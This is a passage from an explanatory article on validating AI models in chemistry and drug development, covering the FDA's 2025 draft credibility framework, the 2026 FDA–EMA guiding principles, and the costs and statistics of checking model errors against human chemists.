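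Expert review needs testing as well. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to measure the combined performance of the model and the person when the two work together. One way to do this is to mix known bad proposals in with the real ones. If a reviewer catches all of 30 planted errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% for the miss rate. This limit applies only to errors like the planted ones, and a reviewer who expects a test may read more carefully than usual.

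### What regulators ask for

Drug companies already send the FDA a good deal of evidence that involves AI. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page counts more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023. The 2025 draft sets out seven steps for showing that such a model is credible:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the *context of use*, meaning the model's exact role and what other evidence will count.
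3. Assess the risk from influence and consequence.
4. Plan how to establish credibility, in proportion to the risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that context.

The plan should describe the model and its training and test data, and explain how the company kept the two datasets apart. Performance figures need confidence intervals, and the company should explain how it estimated the uncertainty of the model's predictions. The draft suggests repeatability studies for estimating this uncertainty.

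If the model falls short, the company can add other evidence so that it relies less on the model, test the model more rigorously, add training data or controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow the context of use. Where a model stays in use, as in manufacturing, the company should keep monitoring it, because its performance can change when incoming data drift away from the training data.

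The draft sets no pass mark, so a company still has to work out and defend something like the error rates above. The draft is also hard to apply to general-purpose language models. Under it, a company that uses a pre-trained model should specify the data the model was trained on, which users of commercial chatbots usually can't do because the developers don't publish that information.

The draft excludes drug discovery, and therefore much of the chemistry in this field. That is reasonable for a compound proposed by a model, because the compound has to pass laboratory and clinical tests before it reaches a patient. The draft also excludes an overnight reaction in a research laboratory, although the danger there is to the staff and the building. It could cover the same reaction in a drug factory, because it lists choosing manufacturing conditions among its examples of AI use.

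In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly published ten principles, which the FDA lists in *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026). They repeat much of the draft's approach in broader terms, including a clear context of use, validation in proportion to risk, and scheduled re-evaluation. The eighth principle calls for testing the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. The EMA says the principles cover every phase from early research onwards and will form the basis for future guidance in each jurisdiction.

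None of this is binding yet. Henderson's *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* reports that public comment on the FDA draft closed in April 2025 and that the agency had not issued a final version more than a year later. The joint principles are voluntary too, and JD Supra's *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* criticises them for giving developers no concrete way to show that they comply. The EMA has begun work on a European guideline. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) explains that most uses of AI in developing medicines also fall outside the strictest requirements of the EU's AI Act.

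In February, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA’s CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies* that the FDA's drug centre planned new guidance on AI in manufacturing for 2026. But by July, the commissioner who had promoted AI at the agency and its chief AI officer had both left. The acting commissioner still called AI a top priority, but Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, found uncertainty about who was leading the work.

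### The cost of over-checking

A check is worth making only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. On average, that harm is e × q × C, where e is the model's error rate, q is the fraction of errors the check catches, and C is the loss from each uncaught error. For reading suggestions with a 10% error rate and a loss of $10 per error, even a perfect check saves an average of $1 per answer. A chemist who spends five minutes verifying each suggestion loses more time than the bad ones would have wasted.

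False alarms are a less obvious problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe, and a check flags nine of these and 5% of the safe ones. It then flags about 59 proposals, of which about 50 are safe. With five in six flags wrong, a reviewer may start approving flagged proposals without checking them, including the nine unsafe ones. Strict rules can also block good ideas, as when ether0's developers rejected every molecule with a ring that no chemist had made before.

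Human chemists make mistakes too, and laboratories let them work without first requiring 30,000 error-free trials. The experts in SciPredict got most of the chemistry questions wrong, and oMeBench's prize-winning annotators accepted a product with a group in the wrong place. It would be inconsistent to demand perfection from a model that replaces a fallible procedure. The fair comparison is between the laboratory's error rates with and without the model, on the same work and with the same safety equipment.

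That comparison takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a model has cut the error rate from 2% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, a laboratory would need about 2,300 reactions with the model and 2,300 without it. Models are easier to test on this scale than chemists are, because testers can put thousands of questions to a model in a day.

A model that makes errors as often as a chemist can still pose a greater risk. A chemist at the bench may notice an odd smell or a rising temperature and stop, while an unattended system reacts only to what its sensors measure. Chemists in different laboratories also tend to make different mistakes, but if 1,000 laboratories use the same model, one dangerous misconception about a reagent can reach all of them at once. A widely used model should therefore meet a stricter standard than each chemist it assists.
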